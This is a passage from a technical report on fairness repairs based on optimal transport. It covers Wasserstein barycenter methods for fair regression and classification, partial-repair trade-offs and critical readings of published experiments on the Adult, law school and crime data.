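| Logistic regression | Splitting | 1 (0.905 to 1.095) | 20.77% |
| Logistic regression | Column-wise | 0.940 (0.842 to 1.038) | 21.32% |
| Random forest | None | 0.484 (0.429 to 0.540) | 16.80% |
| Random forest | Averaging | 1.100 (0.976 to 1.223) | 22.72% |
| Random forest | Splitting | 1 (0.886 to 1.114) | 20.45% |
| Random forest | Column-wise | 1.091 (0.978 to 1.203) | 21.52% |

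Before the repair, both models predicted a high income for women about half as often as for men. Splitting made the two rates exactly equal and had the lowest error rate of the three repairs for both models.

Del Barrio and colleagues measured the ratio of 1 on the same 2,500 records they used to fit the transport plan, so it is not evidence that the method works on new people. After splitting, the men and women in this set are the same list of weighted points, so any model gives both groups the same rate of favourable predictions. The ratio would have been 1 even if the features had been random numbers. The confidence intervals around 1 don't test the plan on people outside this sample either. The plan has no entry for such people, so a lender would have to solve the transport problem again or interpolate, as De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) point out in *A proposal of smooth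 interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*.

The table also gives little evidence that moving whole records helped. Averaging moves whole records, but its ratios were about as far from 1 as those of the column-wise repair, and its error rates were higher. The advantage of splitting over both may therefore come from the splitting itself. A column-wise repair with splitting would have separated the two effects, but the comparison did not include one.

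### How to read the small loss of accuracy

Splitting added 0.13 percentage points of error for logistic regression, or about three more mistakes in 2,500 predictions. For the random forest, it added 3.65 points, or about 91 more mistakes. Both models were trained on unrepaired data, whereas the theoretical bound concerns the best possible model for repaired data, so the experiment does not test the bound. Retraining the models on repaired data might have changed the added error.

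The error rates make the models look better than they are because most people in the data have low incomes. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about 24 percent of people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is wrong about 24 percent of the time. That model also satisfies parity. The forest's error rate was about 7 points below this baseline before the repair and about 3.5 points below it afterwards, so the repair removed roughly half of the forest's advantage. Logistic regression kept nearly all of its advantage, but that was only about 3 points before the repair.

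The accuracy loss also depends on the income threshold. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 and the 89th percentile for women. The paper uses a reconstruction of the data with exact incomes to vary the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. For the fairness interventions it examines, enforcing parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. The small losses in the experiment by del Barrio and colleagues may therefore not carry over to decisions with a more even split between good and bad outcomes.

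The result is also limited to numerical features, because the transport cost is a squared distance between numbers. The experiment therefore leaves out categorical columns such as occupation and marital status. As with the column-wise repair, the guarantee would no longer hold if these columns were added back unrepaired. When Besse and colleagues kept such columns and removed only sex, the accuracy and disparate impact ratio of their models barely changed. They conclude that the other variables had captured the information in the sex column.

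Even among numerical columns, the units affect which records are paired. A difference of $1,000 in capital gains adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance, while a difference of 10 years in age adds 100. The paper's formula does not rescale the columns, and without rescaling, capital gains and losses would largely determine the plan. Splitting would still produce a ratio of 1 on the fitted records, but the repaired records, and therefore the error rate, would differ from those obtained with rescaling.

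### Random repair against geometric repair

Del Barrio and colleagues also measured how much partial repair each model needed for the confidence interval of its ratio to reach 0.8. They averaged the results of random repair over 100 runs.

| Model | Repair | λ needed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.68% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.36% |
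| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.27% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.76% |

Random repair had the lower error rate for both models, and for logistic regression it also needed a smaller λ. But random repair uses splitting for the records it changes, so part of its advantage may come from splitting rather than from the coin toss. Full repair by splitting also achieved a ratio of 1, and its error rates, 20.77 and 20.45 percent, were lower than those of geometric repair in this table.

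The mixture formula for random repair predicts an error rate of 20.68 percent for logistic regression, which matches the reported rate exactly. For the forest it predicts 18.6 percent, lower than the reported 19.27 percent. Counting every piece of a split record as a full record would produce a gap of about this size.

For the forest, geometric repair gave higher ratios than random repair when λ was large. This is consistent with the example in which geometric repair left the groups fully identifiable, because total variation distance describes the worst case, a rule designed to exploit whatever difference remains between the groups. The forest had learned to predict income from unrepaired data, so its fixed thresholds did not necessarily fall in the gap between the repaired groups. A model trained on the partly repaired records could find that gap, particularly if sex helped it predict income.

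Every version of the repair requires knowing each person's group, which rules it out for some uses. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), by Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the US lender Discover Financial Services, lists this method among those that lenders cannot use. They read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as barring lenders from explicitly considering protected status when training a model or making predictions, even to reduce bias.

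## Repairing predictions: fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters

Del Barrio and colleagues could only bound the accuracy lost by repairing the input data. Repairing a model's numerical predictions instead causes a loss that has an exact formula. Two teams found this formula independently in 2020: Chzhen, Denis, Hebiri, Oneto and Pontil, in a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet. Both teams study regression, the prediction of a number such as a salary or a grade, and require exact demographic parity.

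### The exact price of parity

Let f be the most accurate predictor possible, which gives each person the average outcome among people with the same features and the same group. The remaining error, Y − f, is noise that averages zero for every combination of features and group. For any other predictor g, the mean squared error therefore splits into two parts:

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)².

Every model makes the error E(Y − f)², so E(f − g)² is the price of using g instead of f. The theorem states that the lowest price of any predictor that satisfies parity is

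min over ν of Σ w_s × W2(μ_s, ν)²,

where μ_s is the distribution of f in group s and w_s is the group's share of the population. The minimising ν is the Wasserstein barycenter. If the test scores from the start of the report were the best possible predictions, the price would be 31.25. A mean squared error of 100 would rise to 131.25, and no predictor that satisfies parity could do better, whatever its training method.

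The proof has to show that, under parity, the mean squared difference between old and new predictions cannot be lower than this sum, and that some predictor achieves it. Let g be any predictor that satisfies parity, and let ν be the distribution of its predictions. The pairs of old and new predictions in group s form a transport plan from μ_s to ν, so their mean squared difference is at least W2(μ_s, ν)². The overall mean squared difference is therefore at least the weighted sum of these squared distances, which is smallest when ν is the barycenter.

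To prove the other direction, Chzhen and colleagues assume that f has a density in each group. The rank formula then gives every group exactly the barycenter's distribution, so the new predictor satisfies parity. The formula is also the optimal transport map, so the mean squared change in predictions equals the weighted sum.

Since the barycenter averages the groups' scores rank by rank, the best fair predictor has an explicit formula:

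g(x, s) = Σ w_t × Q_t(F_s(f(x, s))), summed over all groups t.

Chzhen and colleagues use their salary example to ask what parity would cost an employer. Suppose the majority makes up 80 percent of the workforce, and that at some rank its members earn $50,000 while minority members earn $40,000. Under the formula, both would earn $48,000. The workforce has four majority members for every minority member, and those five people cost $240,000 both before and after the repair. Total payroll stays the same because the barycenter has the same mean as the original predictions.

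*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) explains that the same repair gives the nearest fair version of any model. If the model is poor, that version may be inaccurate. For example, a model that predicts the same salary for everyone already satisfies parity, so the repair doesn't change it, although far better fair predictors may exist.

Whether the weighted average is optimal depends on how we measure error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* extends the theorem to other measures and shows that, under mild conditions, the best fair predictor still depends only on a person's rank within their group, but the score attached to each rank can change. For cross-entropy, a common error measure for predicted probabilities, the score is the same weighted average. For absolute error, it is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcomes at that rank, which generally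 has no explicit formula. If outcomes contain almost no noise, this median is close to the larger group's score, so nearly all of the adjustment is to the smaller group's scores.

### Models with several outputs

*The price for fairness in a regression framework* (Le Gouic and Loubes, 2020), an earlier version of the paper with Rigollet, also proves the theorem for models that predict several numbers for each person. The increase in error that fairness requires has the same form, with squared distances between lists of numbers.

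When each prediction is a list of numbers, predictions have no natural ranking, so transport maps are needed to identify each person's counterparts in the other groups. A person in group s is matched to a counterpart in group t by mapping their prediction to the barycenter and then to group t. The best fair prediction is the weighted average of the person's own prediction and their counterparts' predictions. With three or more groups, the direct optimal map from s to t may give a different counterpart. When predictions are single numbers, both routes give the same counterpart because every map preserves ranks.

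Le Gouic and Loubes also cover fairness criteria other than parity, as long as the criterion depends only on how predictions are distributed in each group. One example is a cap on how much the groups' average predictions may vary. The smallest increase in mean squared error needed to meet the criterion is then the minimum weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups' original prediction distributions to new ones that meet it. If some predictions are tied, the formula still holds for predictors that may randomize.

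Repairing each output separately is easier but can fail in the same way as repairing data one column at a time. In *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a college that admits applicants only if their predicted chance of accepting an offer is at least 0.45 and their predicted chance of completing the degree is at least 0.6. Everyone it admits comes from one group, even though each prediction has the same distribution in both groups. According to Li and colleagues, the method in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) essentially repairs each output on its own, so it may not prevent this.

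Joint repair is harder to compute because finding the exact barycenter of finite samples in many dimensions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Li and colleagues use an approximation whose weighted sum of squared distances is at most twice the minimum. In its general form, the estimator of Le Gouic and Loubes produces fair predictions only for the records used to fit it. They prove that its distribution converges to the right one as the sample grows, but they do not prove how fast.

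### From formula to algorithm

For predictions that are single numbers, Chzhen and colleagues turn the formula into an algorithm that also works for new people. The algorithm needs labelled records for training and also unlabelled records, which contain a person's features and group but not the outcome.

1. Fit any regression model to the labelled records.
2. Sort the unlabelled records by group and divide each group's records into two halves, one for ranks and one for scores.
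3. Compute the model's prediction for every unlabelled record, add a tiny random number to each, and sort the predictions within each half.
4. For a new person, compute the prediction, add a tiny random number, and find the share of their group's rank half that lies at or below it.
5. Look up the score at that rank in every group's score half, and average these scores, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.

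Suppose the rank half for group A contains predictions of 42, 55, 61 and 78. A prediction of 70 for a new member of A exceeds three of the four, so its rank is 3/4. If the score halves contain 45, 58, 66 and 80 for A and 38, 47, 52 and 60 for B, the scores at that rank are 66 and 52. If the groups are equally large, the repaired prediction is the average of these two scores, 59.

The sorting happens once. After that, each new person requires only a quick search in a sorted list. The repair needs no outcomes, so a developer can use records of recent applicants whose results are still unknown.

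The random numbers break ties. A decision tree, for example, often gives many people the same prediction, and without a tie-break they would all have the same rank. Chzhen and colleagues recommend random numbers between about -0.00001 and 0.00001, which barely change the original predictions but can have a much larger effect on the repaired ones. Suppose a model predicts 50 for everyone in group A and spreads its predictions for an equally large group B between 30 and 70. The repair then spreads group A between 40 and 60, and each person's place in that range depends only on the random numbers.

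### Parity for any model and any population

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the repaired predictions come close to parity whatever the base model and however the data are distributed. For any two groups, the expected KS gap is at most

6/√(N + 1),

where N is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller group. The bound is about 0.6 for 100 records and 0.06 for 10,000. For 35 records or fewer, it is at least 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 3,600 records from the smaller group.

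The bound holds for any model because unfairness can come only from errors in the ranks, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits those errors for every distribution. If we estimate the share of a population below each value from n records, the largest error is on average at most √(π/(2n)). The half of each group's data used to estimate ranks has at least N/2 records, so this average is at most 1.8/√N per group, or about 3.5/√N for two groups. The printed proof includes an unnecessary factor of 2 and gives 7.1/√N, which is more than the theorem states. Removing that factor proves the theorem and gives a tighter bound than it requires. In large samples of equal size, the average gap is closer to 1.7/√N, or 0.17 when N = 100.

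After a developer fits the repair to a sample, the KS gap across the whole population depends on which sample they drew. The expected KS gap is the average over all the samples they might have drawn. The theorem bounds only this average, so the gap for a particular sample may exceed the bound.

Chzhen and colleagues also prove a smaller bound of 2/(N + 2), or exactly 0 if both groups have equally many unlabelled records, but it pools the predictions from all possible samples before comparing the groups, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each group has only four unlabelled records, two used to compute ranks and two used to set scores. A new person whose prediction is above both rank records gets the higher of two possible scores, and everyone else gets the lower one. Over all possible samples, exactly a third of each group gets the higher score. In one particular sample,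 however, the higher rank record might lie at the 90th percentile of group A and the 60th percentile of group B. Then 10 percent of A and 40 percent of B get the higher score, a KS gap of 0.3. The bound of 6/√(N + 1) is therefore the relevant one for an organisation that fits one repair and applies it to everyone.

Both guarantees depend on how the developer obtains and uses the data:

- The repair is group-aware, so the developer must know each new person's group. Group-blind repairs need a different method.
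- New people must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled records of their group.
- The unlabelled records must be separate from the training records. A model often fits its training records more closely than new ones, so the ranks of its training predictions can be misleading for new people.

### When the repaired model is also accurate

Predictions can satisfy parity without being accurate, and the guarantees above hold even for a base model that predicts random numbers. Chzhen and colleagues therefore also bound the average absolute difference between the repaired predictions and those of the best fair predictor. This difference is at most a constant times the largest of three errors: the base model's error, the error in the groups' estimated distributions, and the error in their estimated population shares. The last two shrink in proportion to 1/√N. With plenty of unlabelled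 data, the base model's error is the largest, so the repair adds little error beyond what parity requires.

This result requires assumptions that the parity guarantees do not:

- In each group, the density of the best predictions must stay between two positive constants. This excludes normal distributions, whose density fades towards zero in the tails.
- Large errors of the base model must be very rare for almost every kind of person, with a probability that falls exponentially in the square of the error.
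- The noise that breaks ties must be small compared with the other errors.

Chzhen and colleagues concede that the lower limit on the density is a strong assumption and that real data may violate it. They suspect a weaker condition would be enough, since the method performed well in their experiments. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so developers cannot use it to calculate how many records they need, as they can with the parity bound.

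In *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, Fukuchi (2025) requires only that the base model's average squared error be small, and replaces the limits on the density with milder conditions. Fukuchi also shows that repairing the output of an optimal ordinary method can yield an optimal fair one, meaning that no other fair method's worst-case error shrinks faster. This holds when the ordinary prediction problem is harder than estimating the transport maps, as is common for images, text and other data with many features. A developer can then focus on ordinary accuracy and add the repair afterwards.

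Fukuchi objects that the 2020 bound cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, but this rate is not directly comparable to that of Fukuchi's own bound. The 2020 bound is on absolute error and Fukuchi's is on squared error, and an absolute error of 0.01 corresponds to a squared error of 0.0001.

### Five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the repair on five datasets, with three kinds of base model: regularised linear regression, a kernel method (which can fit curves) and random forests of 1,000 trees. They split each dataset at random into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, repeated this 30 times, and averaged the results.

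The Communities and Crime data describe 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict the rate of violent crime, and the groups are communities with a larger or smaller share of Black residents. The law school data cover 20,649 students and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY) covers young Americans. In both, the task is to predict grade averages, with race as the protected attribute. The other two datasets concern the grades of 649 Portuguese secondary school students and 5,000 students at an unnamed university, with gender as the protected attribute. These are some of the results:

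| Data | Base model | Squared error before | Squared error after | KS gap before | KS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Random forest | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Crime | Linear | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law school | Kernel | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| NLSY | Linear | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| NLSY | Random forest | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Secondary school | Random forest | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
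| University | Random forest | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On the crime data, the repair increased the random forest's squared error by 65 percent, but the theorem implies that most of this increase was unavoidable. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other. The best predictor matches these averages, but a fair predictor must have the same average prediction for both groups. With two groups, this requirement raises the squared error by at least w_A × w_B times the squared difference in averages, which here is 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012, compared with the forest's actual increase of 0.013.

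The law school results are harder to explain. The kernel model's KS gap was only 0.09 before the repair, yet its error rose by 40 percent, from 0.040 to 0.056. To account for this increase, the repair would have to make a mean squared change of 0.016 to the predictions. For predictions between 0 and 1 with this gap, that is possible only if the two groups' predictions are at least 0.7 apart at some rank, which is implausible for groups with such similar distributions. Part of the increase may come from how Chzhen and colleagues chose the models' settings. They shortlisted settings with an error up to 10 percent above the lowest, then took the one with the smallest KS gap.

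Some of the gaps after repair are also suspiciously small. Two random samples from the same distribution always differ a little, so even a fair model has a KS gap on a test set. With about 300 communities per group in each crime test set, chance produces an average gap of about 0.07, so the forest's 0.08 is close to the lowest value the test could show. In the secondary school test sets, which contain only about 195 students, chance would produce an average gap of at least 0.12 for a fair model with continuous predictions, but the reported gap is 0.02. For the university data, chance would produce at least 0.04, but the reported gap is 0.01.

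Such small gaps could occur if the repair used the test records as its unlabelled data, which the algorithm allows because it needs no outcomes. But two rival methods also have gaps below 0.12 on the secondary school data, so the cause may instead be how the gap was measured. The paper does not settle this, so the crime results are better evidence than the school and university results that the repair works for new records.

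### Lower gaps and higher errors than rival methods

The other methods build fairness into training through penalties, constraints or modified decision trees. Chzhen and colleagues compared them with the repair on 15 combinations of dataset and base model. The repair had the smallest KS gap in all 15 and the largest error in 14.

The repair's trade-off between accuracy and fairness varies widely. For linear models on the NLSY data, the most accurate competing method had an error of 0.156 and a KS gap of 0.50, so it left most of the unfairness. The repair had an error of 0.203 and a gap of 0.09. For the kernel method on the same data, the same competing method had an error of 0.066 and a gap of 0.06. The repair halved the gap to 0.03, but its error was 23 percent higher, at 0.081.

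With random forests, the most accurate competing method on most datasets was that of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu. On average, the repair's error was about 12 percent higher than that method's, and its KS gap was 53 percent smaller. Chzhen and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain in fairness exceeds the relative loss of accuracy, but the two percentages measure different things, and a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. On the law school data, the repair's gap was 0.02 instead of 0.04, and its error was 0.064 instead of 0.050.

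The comparison also sets exact parity against methods that only approximate it. A fairer test would plot error against the KS gap for each method and compare errors at the same gap. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked Chzhen and colleagues to discuss why they had not provided such a curve. The barycenter repair can also be used for approximate parity. For example, the version in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the developer choose how far apart the groups' predictions may remain.

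## What parity costs in accuracy, and what stopping partway saves

A developer who finds that exact parity adds too much error can repair the predictions partially. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, derived the partial repair that adds the least error for a given level of unfairness. They measure a predictor's unfairness as the weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups' prediction distributions to their barycenter. For the best possible predictor, this sum equals the error that full parity adds (31.25 for the test scores from the start of the report), so unfairness and error are in the same unit.

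### The first half of the unfairness is cheap to remove

Suppose a predictor may keep at most a fraction α of the original unfairness. The most accurate one is a mixture:

√α × original prediction + (1 − √α) × fully fair prediction.

The mixture moves every prediction a fraction 1 − √α of the way to its fully fair value. The mean squared change, which is the added error, is therefore

(1 − √α)² × full price.

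Each group's distance to the barycenter falls to √α times its original value, so the squared distances, and therefore the unfairness, fall to α times their original values.

No other predictor that keeps at most a fraction α of the unfairness can be more accurate than the mixture. Let g be any such predictor, and let D be the square root of the increase in error under full parity. We can move the groups' original distributions to a common one in two steps, first to g's distributions and then to the barycenter of those. The first step's distance is at most the root mean squared change that g makes to the predictions, and the second's is at most √α × D. The total distance is at least D, because D is the distance to the nearest common distribution. The root mean squared change that g makes is therefore at least (1 − √α) × D, and the square of this bound equals the mixture's increase in error.

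Halving the unfairness causes 8.6 percent of the accuracy loss that full parity would cause, and cutting it to a quarter causes 25 percent. Removing 99 percent of the unfairness causes 81 percent of the loss, so removing the final 1 percent accounts for the other 19 percent.

The trade-off looks this favorable partly because its measures are squared. At α = 1/2, the gap between two people of equal rank in different groups shrinks by only 29 percent. Halving that gap requires α = 1/4, which adds a quarter of the error that full parity adds. Without squaring, the trade-off is linear, because the root mean squared change in predictions is proportional to the share of the gap that closes.

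The same mixtures minimise squared error plus λ times the unfairness, with α = 1/(1 + λ)². Weighting error and unfairness equally (λ = 1) therefore leaves a quarter of the unfairness.

The argument uses only distances between distributions, so it also applies to models with several outputs, such as the college admissions model of Li and colleagues, as long as optimal maps to the joint barycenter exist. The developer then has to choose a common scale for the outputs, because the total error is the sum of their squared errors.

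### The same repair looks different at a pass mark

The favourable curve need not hold for other measures of unfairness. For the test scores, with equally large groups and a pass mark of 60, the mixtures give these results:

| Unfairness kept | Added squared error | KS gap | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.54 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 0.40 | 44% | 6.8% | 0.16 |
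| 25% | 7.8 | 0.29 | 39% | 12% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 14.6 | 0.18 | 34% | 16% | 0.48 |
| 1% | 25.3 | 0.06 | 28% | 22% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 31.25 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 1 |

An employer who halves the unfairness takes on only 8.6 percent of the accuracy loss that full parity would cause, but still passes six people from group A for every one from group B. Passing four people from group B for every five from group A, a ratio of 0.8, takes about 81 percent of the full loss.

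The mixtures also add more error than is needed to equalise pass rates at a single mark. The employer could lower everyone in A who scored between 60 and 66.7 to just below 60, raise everyone in B who scored between 53.3 and 60 to the pass mark of 60, and leave all other scores alone. Then 25 percent of each group would pass, and the added squared error would be about 4.1 instead of 31.25. But the groups would be as unequal as before at a pass mark of 70.

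Chzhen and Schreuder explain why their exact curve is not available for the KS gap or total variation distance. Multiplying all predictions by 10 multiplies both the squared error and their measure of unfairness by 100, but leaves the KS gap and total variation distance unchanged. They prove that low unfairness limits the KS gap if the predictions have bounded densities, but the limit is proportional to the fourth root of the unfairness. With the density bound held fixed, halving the limit requires cutting the unfairness to a sixteenth of its original value, which increases the squared error by 56 percent as much as full parity would. The table shows that the actual gap can fall faster than the limit.

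### Moving everyone a little, or some people all the way

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, show that the choice of measure also determines whose predictions change. With a penalty on the squared W2 distance between two groups, the best predictor is again the mixture, so almost everyone moves part of the way. With a penalty on total variation distance, moving two people closer together earns nothing unless their predictions become equal. The best predictor therefore pairs people across groups and either merges a pair completely or leaves both predictions alone. It merges them if

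w_A × w_B × (difference between the two predictions)² ≤ λ.

With groups of equal size and λ = 25, the cutoff is a difference of 10 points. Predictions of 52 and 58 would both become 55, while predictions of 40 and 70 would not change. The people with the largest gaps get no help until λ is large enough. Generali Lince and colleagues associate the W2 penalty with egalitarian ethics and the total variation penalty with sufficientarian ethics, which aims to secure enough for as many people as possible. In their experiments, W2 penalties gave better trade-offs even when unfairness was measured by total variation.

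They also extend partial repair to models that don't receive the protected attribute. Their method, FAUST, describes each person by the original prediction and by how strongly the features point to one group or the other, and transports these pairs of numbers. They compared it with a group-aware version on three datasets, starting from a linear regression and aiming at full parity:

| Data | Error, group known | Error, group unknown | W2 gap left, known | W2 gap left, unknown |
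|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting age) | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Law school | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Communities and Crime | 1.64 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

All figures are relative to the unrepaired model, so 1.06 means 6 percent more squared error. Without the group label, error was only slightly higher on the first two datasets. On the crime data, error increased by 90 percent without the label and 64 percent with it, though the remaining gap was smaller without it. The theory covers only two groups.

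### Parity only above a threshold

Some decisions concern only people with high predictions. If a hospital uses a risk score to choose patients for intensive monitoring, differences among low-risk patients matter less. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires the groups' distributions to match only above a chosen threshold and fixes the share p of each group that stays at or below it.

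For people whose rank within their group is at most p, the best predictor keeps the original prediction, or lowers it to the threshold if it was higher. Everyone else receives the barycenter's value at their rank, or a value just above the threshold if the barycenter's value is lower.

Suppose the threshold for the test scores is 60 and the top 25 percent of each group should score above it, as they would under full parity. In group A, scores between 60 and 66.7 drop to exactly 60. In group B, scores up to 53.3 stay as they are. The added squared error is 18.9, which is 61 percent of what full parity adds. The reduction is only 39 percent, even though the lower three quarters of the ranks barely change, because these two groups differ most at the top. About a quarter of group A now scores exactly 60, so the decision rule must select only people strictly above 60.

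Le Nhat and colleagues also offer a version that chooses p to minimise the error. On the test scores, it would reduce the added error to 17.4, but only 14 percent of each group would score above 60, compared with 26 percent of all people before the repair. If a high score brings housing aid, this version achieves parity partly by giving aid to about half as many people, which fixing p in advance prevents.

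As with full repair, the expected difference between the groups above the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for any base model. Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method with random forests on the law school and crime data and on 20,640 Californian census areas, divided into north and south. Lowering the threshold extended parity to more of the distribution. As they lowered it, the squared error rose and the KS gap across all predictions fell.

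### What more data can buy

The increases in error given so far assume that the developer knows the best possible predictor. A finite sample adds estimation error. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any method can do in the worst case. A method that reliably keeps unfairness below a fraction α has an error of at least the ordinary estimation error or (1 − √α)² times the increase in error from full parity, whichever is larger. More data reduces only the estimation error.

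Estimation also makes it easy to miss the fairness target. In simulations with 10 features, five groups and 500 records, Chzhen and Schreuder used the permitted α directly in the formula for the mixture, and unfairness exceeded the limit in almost half of the runs. Giving the original prediction a smaller weight kept unfairness within the limit, but error was consistently higher.

Fukuchi's proof that post-processing can be optimal compares fair regression with ordinary regression. The error here is the squared distance to the best fair predictor, so it excludes the accuracy lost by requiring parity. The worst-case error of fair regression cannot be lower than that of ordinary regression, because when all groups are identical, the best fair predictor is also the best ordinary one. A fair method with a lower worst-case error would therefore yield a better ordinary method.

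Fukuchi proves that the repaired method's error is at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary regression error and the error in estimating the transport maps, so post-processing is optimal when regression is harder than estimating the maps. Suppose the outcome depends on four features at a time, and both this dependence and the transport maps have roughly one derivative. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the standard rates are then n^(−1/3) for regression and n^(−2/3) for the maps. With a million records, these are 0.01 and 0.0001 before constants, so the repair adds almost nothing to the error.

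The result requires transport maps that are neither too steep nor too flat, and it guarantees parity only in the limit of large samples. Fukuchi acknowledges that the map estimator may be hard to compute, and the paper contains no experiments.

### What an accuracy loss means in premiums

To see what squared error can mean in money, suppose an insurer expects average claims of $1,200 a year from group A and $800 from an equally large group B, with the same spread of costs within each group. Under full parity, everyone in A pays $200 a year less than their expected claims and everyone in B pays $200 more. Over a 20-year policy, that adds up to $4,000 per person before interest. Halving the unfairness changes each annual premium by $59, and cutting it to a quarter changes each by $100.

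The insurer's total income stays the same only if the weights in the barycenter match the groups' shares of its customers. Chzhen and Schreuder let developers choose other weights, for instance to keep a large group from dominating the result. If group A made up 90 percent of customers and the insurer weighted the groups equally, the average premium would be $1,000, but the average expected claim would be $1,160.

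Customers can also leave. If the insurer starts with 100 people in each group and a tenth of group B cancels, it loses ten people who each paid $200 more than their expected claims, and it falls $2,000 short. At half the unfairness, the same cancellations would leave it $586 short. The squared error doesn't include this cost because it is calculated for a fixed population.

### Whether accuracy against biased labels is worth keeping

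All these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded outcome, which past discrimination can distort. In the linear model that Chzhen and Schreuder study, each outcome is the sum of a score computed from the features, a constant for the person's group, and noise. The features have the same distribution in every group, so the constants, which the paper calls "systematic bias", are the only source of unfairness.

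Suppose the outcomes are supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors gave group A 5 points more than its work deserved and an equally large group B 5 points less. Full repair corrects both biases, which raises the squared error against the recorded ratings by 25 and lowers the squared error against the deserved ratings by 25. Halving the unfairness raises the first error by 2.1 and lowers the second by 12.5.

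Someone who believes that the groups' work really differed by 10 points would call the same repair a loss of 25. The recorded ratings fit both accounts equally well, so we can't tell which is right from any accuracy figure based on them. We need outside evidence, such as new ratings from people who don't know whose work they are judging. The case for a real loss is usually stronger when the outcome is an event, such as an insurance claim, than when it is somebody's judgement.

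Biased labels do not always justify full parity either. If 4 points of the 10-point gap were real, full repair would underrate group A by 2 points and overrate group B by 2. The most accurate mixture would keep 16 percent of the measured unfairness. Every mixture also preserves the order within each group, so if a supervisor wrongly ranked one member of B below another, none can correct the error.

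## Repairing risk scores and yes-or-no decisions

Lenders, courts and hospitals often turn a model's score into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a threshold. Squared error is then a poor measure of a repair's effect, because changing a score matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) instead counts the decisions that a repair changes.

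### Parity at every threshold

If a bank raises its score threshold to lend less, groups that had equal selection rates at the old threshold may have unequal rates at the new one. Jiang and colleagues therefore require the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which keeps selection rates equal at any threshold.

Suppose two groups have these scores, with a quarter of each group at each rank:

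| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving B's scores onto A's raises the 0.4 to 0.7. This changes the decision about this person only if the threshold lies between those two values, which is true of 30 percent of thresholds if all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Across group B, scores move by 0.2 on average, and the repair changes 20 percent of decisions on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that these two quantities are always equal. The smallest average distance that B's scores can move to match A's distribution is the W1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which Feldman and colleagues used. It also equals the gap between the groups' selection rates, averaged over all thresholds.

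The common distribution that changes the fewest decisions is therefore the W1 barycenter, which minimises the weighted sum of W1 distances to the groups. With two groups of unequal size, this is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's decisions change, whether its scores go up or down. If A makes up two-thirds of the population, moving B onto A changes 6.7 percent of all decisions on average, while moving both groups to the W2 barycenter changes 8.9 percent.

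### When parity at one threshold is cheaper

Requiring parity at only one threshold does not reduce the number of decisions that change, compared with moving all of B's scores onto A's. At a threshold of 0.45, three quarters of A and one quarter of B pass. If B is the smaller group, equalising the rates with the fewest changes means changing the decisions for half of B, and moving B's scores onto A's changes those same decisions.

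As with the single pass mark in the previous section, the scores move less. Raising B's scores of 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.45 is enough, and it moves B's scores by 0.05 on average instead of 0.2.

Parity at one threshold can also cause fewer errors there. Jiang and colleagues predicted which of 41,188 people would subscribe to a bank's term deposit, with five age groups as the protected attribute:

| Repair | Error at 0.5 | Error averaged over thresholds | Gap averaged over thresholds |
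|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 |
| Parity at 0.5 only | 9.7% | 18.1% | 1.06 |
| Equal distributions | 10.0% | 14.4% | 0.06 |

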